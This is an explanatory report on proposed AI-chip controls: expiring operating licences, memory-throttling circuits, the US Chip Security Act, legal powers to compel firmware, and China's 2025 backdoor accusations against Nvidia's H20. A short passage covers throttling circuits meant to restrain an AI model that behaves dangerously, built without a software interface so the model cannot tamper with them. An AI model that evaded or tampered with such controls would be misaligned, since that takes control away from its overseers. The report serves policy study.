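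The blocks would also tie a chip to its authoriser for life, because the authoriser's public key is part of the wiring. In the firmware design, the maker can replace the regulator's public key with an update. If the authoriser lost every copy of its signing keys, the chips would never work again, so Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. A design mistake in the blocks could also stop legitimate work, and an update could not rewire them.

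Nobody has built a chip of this kind. New hardware takes years to design and manufacture, and an update could not add the blocks to H100s or Blackwell GPUs already sold. *The Open-Weight Paradox* predicts that older chips without such controls will stay in use for a substantial period even if governments require the controls in every new chip.

### Slowing a chip instead of stopping it

In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) propose circuits that would restrict a GPU's access to its memory. They want to restrain an AI model that has started to behave dangerously, without shutting down everything else on the machine. A government could use the same circuits just as effectively to put pressure on a chip's owner.

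Researchers tested ways to slow a chip on a simulated A100 running the calculations behind a chatbot. The model processes the user's prompt in a phase called prefill, then writes the answer in a phase called decode. Cutting the usable size of a shared memory store called the L2 cache to one-eighth reduced prefill performance by 80%, so that the work took five times as long, but reduced decode performance by only 3%. Making the same cache respond eight times more slowly reduced decode performance by 80% and prefill performance by 3%. Limiting how much data could move at once reduced prefill performance by 63% to 66% and decode performance by under 20%. An issuer could therefore choose both how much to slow a chip and which kind of work to slow.

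The change would be very fast. The circuits switch in one clock cycle, and performance in the prefill tests settled within 5,000 to 80,000 cycles. At the A100's clock speed, 80,000 cycles is about 57 microseconds. (The paper gives about 50 milliseconds, apparently a slip in the units.)

The trigger for the slowdown is much less developed. Ma and colleagues mention a detector on the chip, which would depend on advances in understanding what AI models are doing, or an order from a trusted authority, which the chip would have to validate cryptographically. Like a shutdown command, an outside order fails if it doesn't reach the chip. A designer could avoid this by having the chip slow down when its licence expires, as in the RAND version.

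Slowing a chip by mistake would harm its owner less than shutting it down, but deliberate slowing would be harder to prove. The circuits have no interface visible to software, so that an AI model cannot tamper with them, but this also means the owner's software could not read their settings. The owner would notice jobs taking longer, and might spend weeks checking for network or cooling faults before suspecting a foreign government. These results come from a simulation of one older GPU, so how noticeable the slowdown would be in a real data centre is a guess.

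### Why a refusal to renew is enough

Every operating licence is set to run out, so the issuer can stop a chip by not renewing its licence. A firewall can't prevent this because there is no hostile message to block. Petrie describes the expiry as an advantage, since regulators could withdraw the use of chips "simply by not re-issuing new licenses". He also suggests that they could delay licences more broadly if a frontier AI system turned out to have very dangerous capabilities. Honest owners would then also lose the use of their chips.

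Suppose that a company has 100,000 chips with 30-day licences, and that the renewal dates are spread evenly over the month. About 3,333 licences come up for renewal each day. If the issuer stops renewing, the number of stopped chips is:

stopped chips = 100,000 × days without renewals ÷ 30

After 3 days, 10,000 chips have stopped. Half have stopped after 15 days, and all of them after 30. The issuer has not sent anything, and the company has had a few weeks to reconsider its position in the dispute.

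Suppose instead that the issuer's signing system breaks down for three days. The same 10,000 chips stop, but they stop gradually, so the company loses only about 5% of its total computing time over the three days. The effect on large jobs could be much worse, since AI servers commonly hold eight GPUs that work together. If renewal dates are spread randomly among the GPUs, about 57% of the servers will have at least one stopped GPU by the end of the third day. Giving all the GPUs in a server the same date would reduce that to 10%.

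If all 100,000 chips shared one date, a 3-day breakdown would have a one in ten chance of hitting that date and stopping them all. Otherwise, it would do no harm.

The length of the licence determines how quickly an issuer can act and how much harm an accident does. The last column adds a grace period, during which a chip keeps working after its licence expires.

| Licence length | Chips stopped after 3 days without renewals | Days until every chip stops | Days until every chip stops, with 7 days' grace |
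|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 100,000 | 1 | 8 |
| 7 days | About 43,000 | 7 | 14 |
| 30 days | 10,000 | 30 | 37 |
| 1 year | About 820 | 365 | 372 |

With a 7-day grace period, a 3-day breakdown stops no chips at any of these licence lengths. An owner could get similar protection by renewing each licence a week early, if the issuer allowed it. Regulators have reason to resist, because a smuggled chip would get the extra week too. O'Gara and colleagues note that smaller allowances would mean more frequent renewals, with benefits and drawbacks for governance, and they leave the right size open.

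### Fail-closed and fail-open rules

A device fails closed if it stops when a required permission or connection is missing, and fails open if it keeps working. A shutdown command fails open because a chip that never receives it keeps working. The licensing designs fail closed because they are mainly meant to make stolen and smuggled chips useless, and a smuggler has no reason to stay in touch with the regulator.

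Whether a chip keeps running or shuts down when its licence fails to arrive determines who is harmed by a mistake. Under a fail-open rule, a broken network or an overworked licensing office doesn't affect the owner, but the issuing state temporarily loses control of some chips. Under a fail-closed rule, the state keeps control, but the same failures stop the owner's business. This would matter less if the chip could distinguish a breakdown from a refusal, but in both cases it receives no licence. A signed notice of refusal would help only if it reached the chip, which again requires a connection. Any grace period therefore has to apply to sanctioned owners as well as to those affected by a breakdown.

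One compromise is for a chip to drop to half speed when its licence expires and stop only some weeks later, which would give an honest owner an early and obvious warning. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) includes another, in which a chip needs a current licence only for computations above a certain size. A breakdown at the issuer would then interrupt the training of a large AI model, while a hospital's much smaller jobs could continue. But the chip would have to measure the size of a job reliably, even when the job is spread over many chips, which is harder than counting its own clock cycles.

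None of these compromises changes who issues the licences. Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disablement is political, because it would create "a single point of geopolitical leverage" that many states would refuse to accept. Some researchers would require several governments to approve before anyone could disable a chip, but Ansari says nobody has worked this out in detail.

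## What US law would require and could compel

No US law yet requires an AI chip to report its location or to have an off switch. The Chip Security Act, which Congress could pass in December 2026 as part of its annual defence bill, would make exporters show that their chips have not ended up in China or another prohibited country. A June version of the bill would neither order the Commerce Department to require kill switches nor forbid them. Foreign buyers also have to consider older laws, which the US government might use to make a chipmaker change its products.

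### How the Chip Security Act changed

The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would have required a location check on the chip itself. A bipartisan group that included Foster introduced a House version the same month, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Smuggling Case Shows Urgent Need for Bipartisan Chip Security Act*. In July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) listed inspections and company certifications as alternatives to a location signal. An August draft from the U.S. House of Representatives (2025), written for the previous year's defence bill, extended the deadline from 180 days to a year.

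The House Foreign Affairs Committee, which is responsible for export controls, approved a version of the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026 (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). Representative Bill Huizenga then offered a revised text as an amendment to the new defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The table compares three of these versions. Its middle column relies on passages quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026).

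| | May 2025 Senate bill | March 2026 committee version | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Commerce must require | Location verification on each chip | A mechanism that reveals illegal diversion, "to the maximum extent practicable" | A mechanism that reveals illegal diversion, in line with Commerce's own recommendations |
| Deadline | 180 days | 1 year | 1 year |
| Reporting to BIS | Licence holders must report credible signs of diversion or tampering | The final rule must include a duty to report failed checks | The final rule may include a duty to report failed checks |
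| Stronger mechanisms | Commerce studies them within 1 year and must require any it finds appropriate | Commerce studies them within 2 years and may require them | Commerce studies them within 2 years and may require them |

The June text covers data-centre AI chips and the computers that contain them, identified by export-control category. It excludes ordinary central processors, network switch chips and products not designed or marketed for data centres. Chips inside the United States are also exempt. The requirement applies when someone exports a chip, ships it from one foreign country to another or transfers it within a foreign country. A GPU already running in Frankfurt would therefore not need a new mechanism unless it changed hands or crossed a border.

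Prohibited destinations include countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, and any other country that Commerce chooses. Commerce could later add a country that is acceptable today.

### What would count as proof

An exporter could satisfy the Act without any new feature in the chip. The June text lists these methods:

- **Inspections:** someone periodically audits or counts the chips at the approved site.
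- **Attestations:** a company confirms that all the chips are accounted for. The company must have its headquarters in the United States, belong to one that does, or have Commerce's approval as reliable.
- **Location signals:** the chip answers timed pings from a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware.
- **Other mechanisms:** Commerce accepts another method that shows with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

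Commerce would choose among these methods and could set different requirements for different regions and companies. An American cloud company in Malaysia might be able to attest by signing a statement every few months, while a Malaysian competitor had to answer pings. Attestation favours American companies because it depends on continuous control over how the chips are operated, repaired and disposed of.

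Rehman, who has no legal training and favours stricter controls, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random. An owner who knew the date could move incriminating equipment beforehand or bring in dummy servers like those in the alleged Super Micro scheme. This is a serious weakness if Commerce relies on inspections alone, but the text does not stop it from requiring surprise visits.

Rehman also considers the deadlines much too long. If the June text became law on 31 December 2026, Commerce would have to report to Congress by late July 2027, propose rules by late September and issue a final rule by the end of that year. The first study of stronger mechanisms would be due at the end of 2028, and Commerce would have two more years to require them, so a requirement might not arrive until the end of 2030. Commerce could act sooner than these deadlines.

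The direct cost to the government would be small. *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office's (CBO) cost estimate for the March version of the bill, puts it at 10 extra employees and $12 million through 2031. CBO expects companies would spend less than $214 million a year supplying information that Commerce requested. That figure excludes what exporters would spend on mechanisms needed to get a licence, because CBO does not count licence conditions as mandates on private companies.

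A foreign owner's most immediate concern may be the information the US government could collect. Under the June text, Commerce could keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip that had left the United States. It could demand details from anyone involved in designing, selling or physically guarding the chips. The rules would have to explain how companies could comply in countries whose laws restrict data transfers, but the text does not let a foreign government veto the record.

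### What the bill says about kill switches

The 2025 Senate bill gave buyers more reason to worry that their chips could be disabled. Commerce would have studied ways to check what work a chip was doing and "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. If it found such methods appropriate, it would have had to require them in future exports. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy concluded that this could mean slowing chips or adding a kill switch. The wording supports that reading, especially because the study could consider mechanisms serving "any national security or foreign policy objective" Commerce thought appropriate.

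The June text drops both studies and adds that nobody may interpret the section as directing Commerce to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing confines a device to an approved area). The same rule covers mechanisms that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity and location checks that need physical changes to hardware.

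This safeguard prevents anyone from reading the Act as an order to require kill switches, but it does not ban them, so Commerce might still choose to require one. That would be hard to justify under the first set of rules, because a kill switch does not show where a chip is. The later rules on stronger mechanisms are less restrictive, since Commerce could study any method of preventing "unauthorized use". A chipmaker that challenged a kill-switch requirement in court could cite the safeguard as evidence that Congress did not want kill switches, but the outcome would be uncertain. The June text also leaves Commerce's powers under other laws intact.

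### The dispute over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The bill's sponsors had said that the necessary technology already existed. Foster recalled that Nvidia staff privately reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia did not respond to MIT Technology Review's questions about it.

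Foster sponsors the bill and has nothing in writing to support his account, but the H100 prototype and Fleet Intelligence make it plausible. The bill's wording also resolves much of the objection, since Commerce could require only techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" when the Act became law. Inspections alone could satisfy that requirement, and export officials have carried them out for years. However, it is still fair to call the reliability of pings across thousands of foreign data centres "untested".

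The SIA's other objection is harder to dismiss. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* quotes its warning that rushed security requirements could end up "undermining global trust in American semiconductor technologies". Even a feasible feature could have that effect. GeoComply, one of the companies that signed a letter supporting the bill, called better location verification a straightforward win for American security and industry. GeoComply sells location checks, so it could profit from the requirement.

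### Where the bill stands

In July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that senators planned to add the Act to their defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act, which would restrict sales of advanced chips to China, and the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales of the equipment that makes them. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The US administration has also shown little interest in new limits. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" (PBS News, 2026, *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*).

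Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the three measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval congressional leaders needed to include them in the defence bill, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act has a good chance of becoming law. But as of 4 December, leaders had not released the final bill, and the wording on kill switches could still change.

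### Foster's plans for operating licences

In May 2025, Foster told Reuters about his plan to stop improperly licensed chips from starting up. The Chip Security Act, which he later sponsored, includes no such measure.

He now intends to introduce a stricter bill in the new year. It would require a licence to operate advanced GPUs and verification of that licence before a chip could connect, according to Newsroom America. He has not published the bill's text. If "connect" means joining a network, an isolated data centre might be able to keep running without a licence. If it means starting the chip, the owner would face the fail-closed problem described earlier. The bill would also have to specify who issues the licences, how long they last and whether they apply to chips already sold.

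### Orders to stop exports

To turn a location check into an off switch, the US government would have to get Nvidia to sign new firmware and the chip's owner to install it. US law is clear about only some of the orders that could help the government do this.

The US government's power to forbid exports is settled. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence for a product by sending the company a letter, without first publishing a rule. Nvidia received such letters in August 2022 for the A100 and H100, and in April 2025 for the H20, a weaker chip it had designed for China.

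Export controls also cover software, so the government can stop a company from sending updates. After Commerce put the Chinese company Huawei on its trade blacklist in May 2019, it issued a temporary licence that let American companies keep supporting Huawei's existing phones and networks. That licence lapsed in August 2020. Cutting off an AI chip's updates would leave security holes unfixed, but the chip would keep running.

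A chip with an expiring operating licence would stop running if the licence were not renewed. Commerce could therefore use an ordinary export ban as a kill switch by forbidding the company to send renewals, and no engineer would have to write harmful code. In December 2024, BIS stated that its existing controls cover software keys that unlock hardware or renew permission to use it.

Commerce can also attach conditions to export licences. CBO notes that applicants have no presumption of approval, which gives Commerce considerable bargaining power. A chipmaker could refuse to add a feature, but it might lose a foreign market. No one has tested whether Commerce could use such conditions to make a company alter chips its customers already own.

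### Orders to hand over data or keys

The US government has well-established powers to get data from American companies. Export rules require companies to keep transaction records and give them to BIS on request. Courts can also issue warrants that compel cloud and communications providers to produce data stored abroad. A customer that streams telemetry to Nvidia should assume that US agencies could obtain it, even if the service was built for another purpose.

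Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government secretly direct a communications provider to supply "information, facilities, or assistance" needed to collect the communications of foreigners abroad. In 2024 Congress extended this power to other service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. The amended law was due to expire in April 2026 unless Congress renewed it.

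A company that only designs chips does not obviously fit this definition, but one that runs an online service connected to its customers' servers is a more plausible target. The public does not know whether "assistance" could include signing altered firmware, partly because the court that hears such disputes works mostly in secret. The statute is about gathering intelligence, so it would be a poor basis for an order to disable a chip.

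The government might instead demand the signing key and write the firmware itself. The closest case involved Lavabit, a small encrypted email service. In 2013 a federal court ordered it to hand over the private key that protected all its users' traffic, although investigators were interested in only one account. Lavabit's owner shut the service down. In 2014 an appeals court upheld the penalties for disobeying the order because Lavabit had not raised its main arguments in time, so the court did not decide whether the government could demand such a key.

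### The Apple–FBI dispute

In 2016 the US government tried to make Apple write and sign software against its will. The FBI had an iPhone used by one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, but it could not safely guess the passcode because the phone might erase its data after ten wrong attempts. On 16 February a magistrate judge ordered Apple to supply software that would disable the erasure, let the FBI enter guesses electronically and remove the delays between them.

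The FBI needed Apple because the phone would accept only software that Apple had signed, just as an Nvidia GPU accepts only firmware that Nvidia has signed. Apple estimated that the job would take six to ten engineers two to four weeks.

The order rested on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders they need to carry out their work. In 1977 the Supreme Court ruled that a court could use the act to make a telephone company help install a device that recorded dialled numbers. The government argued that Apple's help was likewise necessary and would not be unreasonably burdensome. Apple replied that the telephone company had used its existing equipment, whereas Apple would have to create a tool that endangered its other customers. It also argued that Congress had never authorised such orders and that forcing its engineers to write code violated the company's right to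 free speech.

No higher court ruled on the dispute. On 28 March the government withdrew its request because an outside party had helped the FBI get into the phone. A month earlier, a magistrate judge in Brooklyn had refused a similar request in a drug case, even though Apple could have extracted data from that older phone without writing a new operating system. The government challenged that ruling, then dropped the case when someone supplied the passcode. A magistrate judge's decision does not bind other courts, so the law on compelled software remains unsettled.

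An order against an AI chipmaker would face further obstacles. In the iPhone case, the FBI already had the phone, and its legal owner, the attacker's employer, had agreed to the search. The owner of a foreign data centre, by contrast, would be the target of the order and could decline the update. The All Writs Act also helps a court only to carry out a power it already has, such as enforcing a search warrant. A government that wanted to disable thousands of foreign GPUs in a trade dispute would have no warrant to enforce. The Act might be more useful for reaching one suspect's data on a server that investigators had already seized.

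### The same test for China

On paper, Chinese law gives the state broader powers over companies than US law does. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Lawyers engaged by Huawei have argued that this does not allow agencies to order a manufacturer to plant a backdoor. The law does not mention backdoors, and it requires intelligence agencies to respect legal rights. But the duty to cooperate has no clear limit, and a Chinese company could hardly fight such an order in public as Apple did. The public does not know how often the authorities have used the law to change a product.

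China's rules on security flaws are more specific. Since September 2021, makers of network products have had to tell the industry ministry about any flaw in them within two days of learning of it, possibly long before a fix is ready. The ministry shares the reports with other agencies. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, writing for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found in 2023 that the recipients include bodies connected to the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service. The state could then exploit a flaw without asking the maker to change anything.

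In 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud discovered a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used program, and the company reported it to the American foundation that maintains the software. China's industry ministry suspended a cooperation agreement with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry too. The United States has no equivalent general duty to report unfixed flaws to the government within two days, although its agencies sometimes keep secret the flaws they find. A buyer who replaces Nvidia's chips with Huawei's would escape American control over Nvidia's firmware, but Huawei would have to follow China's reporting rules.

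## China's questions to Nvidia and Nvidia's denial

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), summoned Nvidia and asked whether its H20 AI chip contained a backdoor. Nvidia had designed the H20 for Chinese customers to stay within US export limits. The US government had blocked H20 sales in April and allowed them again in July, about two weeks before the summons.

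### What the regulator alleged and demanded

In a brief statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the CAC said that serious security problems had come to light in Nvidia's chips. It noted that US lawmakers wanted tracking features in exported chips, and added that US AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's "tracking and location" and "remote shutdown" technologies were "already mature". The statement did not mention any test of an H20.

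The CAC told Nvidia to explain the risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20s it sold in China and to submit supporting materials. The CAC did not publish a list of those materials, so outsiders cannot tell whether it wanted circuit designs, firmware source code or only a written assurance.

The remark about the experts became stronger as news outlets repeated it. The English version from the state news agency Xinhua, *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), says the technologies "have matured". Caixin Global's *CX Briefing* (2025) describes them as "built into the chip". These claims differ because engineers can know how to build a remote shutdown without having put one in a product. The CAC's own wording fits either reading.

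The regulator cited China's Cybersecurity Law, Data Security Law and Personal Information Protection Law. The newsletter Geopolitechs identifies an article in each that lets officials summon a company when they find a significant risk and require it to fix the problem. The personal-information law also lets them require a company to commission an outside compliance audit. These articles mainly cover companies that run networks or process data. Nvidia mostly sold H20s for other companies to run, so the articles match its role only loosely. However, another part of the Cybersecurity Law penalises suppliers that leave security flaws in their products unfixed.

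A summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law, and it does not open a formal investigation. The fines that Geopolitechs considered likely were at most 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) for the company. Nvidia's revenue in China was $17 billion in its previous financial year, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025), so the maximum fine was equal to about two minutes of that revenue.

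The main danger for Nvidia was a cybersecurity review, which is separate from a summons and can shut a product out of much of the market. The CAC began reviewing the American memory-chip maker Micron on 31 March 2023 and announced on 21 May that it had failed. Operators of critical infrastructure, mainly government bodies and state-owned companies, then had to stop buying from Micron, and many private companies became wary too. When the CAC summoned Nvidia, nobody in the Chinese government had publicly mentioned such a review of the company.

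### Who the "US AI experts" were

The CAC did not name its experts. Its most likely source is the Reuters article of 5 May 2025, in which Representative Bill Foster described his plans for chip controls. *Nvidia summoned by China's cyberspace watchdog over security risks* (2025), from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, put Foster's remarks directly after the CAC's sentence about the experts. Foster is a former particle physicist who has designed chips. Reuters also interviewed independent technical experts, who agreed with him about tracking.

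Foster told Reuters that the technology to track chips was readily available and that much of it was already built into Nvidia's products. That is close to what the CAC reported. But Reuters added that the technology was not in broad use, and its main example was Google, which tracks the AI chips in its own data centres. Tim Fist, a former engineer at the Institute for Progress, told Reuters that if US officials adopted tracking, it could show them roughly which country a chip was in. At the time, he said, the export-control agency had "no idea" which chips abroad it should investigate.

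The evidence for a mature shutdown technology is much weaker. Foster wanted to stop improperly licensed chips from starting, but Reuters described this as more complex than checking location. The feature was evidently unfinished, since Foster said he was ready to ask chipmakers, "How would you actually implement this?" The Chip Security Act, which he helped introduce ten days later, left out the start-up lock.

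An official American document gave the CAC better support for its concern about tracking. A week before the summons, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended using "new and existing location verification features on advanced AI compute" to keep chips out of countries of concern. A Chinese official could reasonably ask which features already existed. The passage of the plan that Geopolitechs reproduces does not mention remote shutdown.

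### The state-media articles

On 1 August, the day after the summons, a commentary called "Nvidia, how can I trust you?" demanded "convincing security proofs" from the company. According to the China Media Project, a research group, it was posted on WeChat, a Chinese messaging app, by the commentary account of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's official newspaper. A young commentator, Meng Fanzhe, wrote it and signed off as "Your Party newspaper commentary guy". The newspaper never printed it, but news organisations around the world attributed it to the *People's Daily*, whose commentaries can signal the views of the top leadership.

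David Bandurski, who runs the China Media Project, argues that the mistake made the post look like a formal rebuke when it was an informal attack meant to spread on social media. The correction matters for judging how firmly China's leaders had made up their minds. Meng was still writing on an official account, so the post wasn't a private opinion. Reuters' *China state media says Nvidia must provide 'security proofs' to regain trust* (2025) did mention that the commentary had appeared on social media, but its headline credited it to state media in general.

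A more technical article followed on 10 August from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account with ties to the state broadcaster CCTV, according to Reuters. In machine translation, the article, *How the United States Installs 'Backdoors' in Chips* (2025), describes several ways to disable an H20. The table compares them with what was publicly known about the chip.

| Method | How it would stop or slow the chip | What was publicly known about the H20 |
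|---|---|---|
| Hidden circuit in the power-management module | It cuts the power or makes the voltage unstable after a set running time, or at a set temperature or voltage | Nobody had shown such a circuit |
| Altered start-up firmware | It checks the chip's location or authorisation, then blocks the chip or limits its performance | Chips of this generation check Nvidia's signature on firmware; nobody had shown a check of location or authorisation |
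| Software update | It carries an instruction that activates a hidden function | Owners do install Nvidia's updates; nobody had identified such an instruction |
| Expiring licence | The maker stops issuing licences | Researchers had proposed this for AI chips; nobody had shown it in the H20 |

Most of these methods are technically possible, but the article contains no measurements, circuit photographs or firmware code, and no example of an H20 that stopped working. It quotes an unnamed expert from Qianxin, a Chinese security company, who said that a disabling circuit would be relatively easy to add during production, though expensive, but did not claim to have found one.

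The article's simplest example is a chip that shuts down after 500 hours of use, which a GPU running day and night would reach in just under 21 days. Nvidia had been selling H20s in China for well over a year, so customers would have noticed a timer that short. A timer set for several years, or a trigger that needed an unusual combination of conditions, could have escaped notice. But a timer fixed before sale would be a poor tool for coercion, because the US government would have to decide in advance when the chips would shut down.

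The most realistic backdoor method in the article is an update to CUDA, Nvidia's software platform for programming GPUs. Developers who want the newest features have to install new software, and often a new driver, so a route for delivering a backdoor already exists. Owners cannot read all of this code, but they can try an update on one server before installing it on thousands, and an isolated data centre would not send any data out. The article also warns that such a backdoor could record keystrokes and capture screens, but this would yield little on a GPU server with no keyboard or screen.

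Yuyuan Tantian also drew on the CNAS report *Secure, Governable Chips*, which said that leading chips already had many of the features on-chip controls would need, such as signed firmware. The article presents the report as a mechanism that the United States had systematically designed, but CNAS is a private think tank and the report was a set of recommendations.

The paper's best argument, which concerns motive, is that Nvidia sold the H20 almost entirely to China, so a switch in that model could hurt Chinese users without affecting anyone else. This makes the H20 a more plausible place for a kill switch than a chip sold worldwide, but it is not evidence that Nvidia installed one. Nvidia also had a strong commercial reason not to, since finding one in a single chip could have ended all H20 sales.

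The article ends with complaints unrelated to security. It says the H20 has only about 20% of the H100's computing power and performs 0.37 trillion operations per second per watt, below the 0.5 required by a Chinese energy-efficiency standard. It closes by reminding consumers that they can choose not to buy the chip. The complaints would apply equally to a chip with no backdoor, which suggests that the article was meant to discourage purchases as much as to report a security risk.

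### Nvidia's denial

Nvidia denied the allegation on the day of the summons, saying its chips had no backdoors giving anyone "a remote way to access or control them" (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*). On 5 August the company published a longer answer, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, by its chief security officer, David Reber Jr.

Nvidia's post, published in English and Chinese, also urged American policymakers to give up proposals for controls in hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. Bloomberg's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025) reports that on the same day, a senior US official said the government was discussing "software or physical changes" to improve chip tracking.

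Reber wrote that Nvidia's chips had no backdoors, kill switches or spyware and never would. The denial deserves some weight because Nvidia is a listed company, and a proven lie could bring investor lawsuits and drive away foreign customers. But Reber did not publish any test results, and his promise about the future depends on Nvidia's ability to resist a government order.

The post also does not fully answer the CAC. The regulator had asked about vulnerabilities as well as backdoors, and a chip can have accidental flaws that let an intruder in, but Reber discussed only deliberate controls. He also did not state whether an H20 could report its location or help a server work it out, although tracking was half of what the CAC had asked about. A reader might take "no spyware" to cover tracking, but supporters of location checks would not call them spyware.

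Nvidia had answered a similar question that summer from U.S. Representative August Pfluger, who asked after a June 2025 House hearing about backdoors that foreign manufacturers might hide in AI hardware. NVIDIA (2025) replied in writing that it tested its products rigorously "at every level of the stack" and had "a high degree of confidence" in its products and partners, but it gave him no test results either.

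### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Reber devoted the rest of his post to what governments should require. He called built-in kill switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" because anyone who took control of one could use it. He argued that good security relies on several layers of protection, so that one failure cannot bring down a whole system. He cited the history of the Clipper chip as a warning and compared a kill switch to a remote control that a car dealer keeps for a buyer's parking brake.

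Reber's argument is a good one against a secret switch, or one that works with a single stolen key. It answers the published proposals less completely. He wrote that there is no such thing as a "good" secret backdoor, but an operating licence need not be secret, since every buyer could know about it. His concern about a single point of failure still applies, because whoever controlled the signing key could stop the chips.

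The same concern applies, to a lesser degree, to Nvidia's exclusive right to sign firmware, although the signing key alone cannot stop a chip that is already running. If hard-coded controls with one keyholder are "always a bad idea", to quote a heading in the post, customers could fairly ask Nvidia to let someone else check what it signs. Reber himself listed "independent validation" among the proper ways to secure a product.

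Supporters compare the chip features to location tracking and remote wipe on phones. Reber replied that "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". He was right about remote wipe, which a phone's owner can use against a thief. However, his reply addressed kill switches, and supporters also use the comparison to defend location checks, which cannot disable anything.

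The phone example also shows that user control matters more than whether a function is in hardware or software. A shut-off circuit that only the owner could operate would be harmless, while compulsory firmware with an expiring licence could stop a data centre. Reber tended to merge the two distinctions, treating software as acceptable and hardware as dangerous.

### Consent and the later compulsory tool

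Reber approved of software for diagnostics, monitoring and updates if it was open and ran "with the user's knowledge and consent". Fleet Intelligence initially fitted that description, since Nvidia said any location verification would be voluntary, according to Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*. In a statement to CNBC carried by Vietnam Star, Nvidia also said "there is no kill switch" and that neither the company nor outsiders could use the software to disable chips.

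Nvidia's decision, announced in November 2026, to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States does not contradict that statement. The tool is public, neoclouds that accept it will know it is there, and nobody has shown that it can stop a GPU.

The change is much harder to reconcile with what Reber wrote about consent. Reber distinguished a phone's features from a backdoor on the grounds that they are "optional" and "controlled by the user". A neocloud that installs the tool because it needs Nvidia's chips has agreed to it, as any customer agrees to a supplier's terms, but the tool no longer fits that description. The neocloud can still refuse by buying other chips, if it can find any that meet its needs.

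Nvidia's attitude to Washington also changed. In 2025, Reber had told policymakers that kill switches would "fracture trust in U.S. technology". In the 2026 announcement, Nvidia said it looked forward to working with Congress and the administration against smuggling. It had also created a national-security team, led by a new vice president for global intelligence. The team's members have government experience and will deal with the intelligence community. A regulator in Beijing who doubted Nvidia's independence from the US government in 2025 would have more reason to doubt it now, although the team is not evidence of a backdoor, and a company facing heightened scrutiny of its export compliance has obvious reasons to set up such a team.

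### What outside experts thought

Most of the independent commentary was about politics. Chen (2025), in *For Nvidia*, drew on his advice to clients of The Asia Group, a consultancy. He thought the summons was probably a signal to a Chinese audience that Beijing would stand up to American policy. He noted that the CAC had let H20 sales continue and that some earlier summonses, including one to Walmart that March, had ended without further action.

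Chen also reported that people close to the CAC worried that the United States might one day threaten China by remotely disabling Nvidia chips. If that worry motivated the CAC, it could have been warning Nvidia not to accept a kill switch, without believing that the H20 already had one. That would explain why the CAC relied on American proposals in its statement, but not why it asserted that Nvidia's chips had serious security problems.

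Technical experts said little, perhaps because the CAC had given them so little to examine. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025), a blog post by the well-known security writer Bruce Schneier, repeated the accusation without judging it. A reader's comment under the post quotes Paul Triolo, a China technology expert at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, who was "skeptical" that Nvidia had built in a deliberate backdoor and pointed to the lack of detail in the announcement.

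Other readers of the blog raised practical objections. One asked how a shutdown command would reach a GPU that does not handle its server's networking. This is a sound objection to a direct command, but a timer would need no command, and the server could pass on an instruction hidden in an update. Another reader suggested that anyone who believed the story could grind down a sample chip layer by layer and look for extra circuits. These comments come from members of the public and are only as credible as their reasoning.

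### The missing evidence and the missing verdict

Neither side has published technical evidence. The CAC has not released a test of the H20, and Nvidia has not released an independent examination of the chip or any materials it gave the regulator. Two weeks after the summons, unnamed sources said that the US government had hidden trackers in shipments of AI servers, according to DW's *消息人士：美国在AI芯片货物中暗装定位追踪器* (2025), but such trackers would not be a feature of the chip.

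China's silence is modest evidence that it did not find a kill switch. Its government had plenty of H20s to study and could have embarrassed both Nvidia and Washington by publishing a discovery. But it might have kept a discovery secret to avoid revealing how it examines foreign chips.

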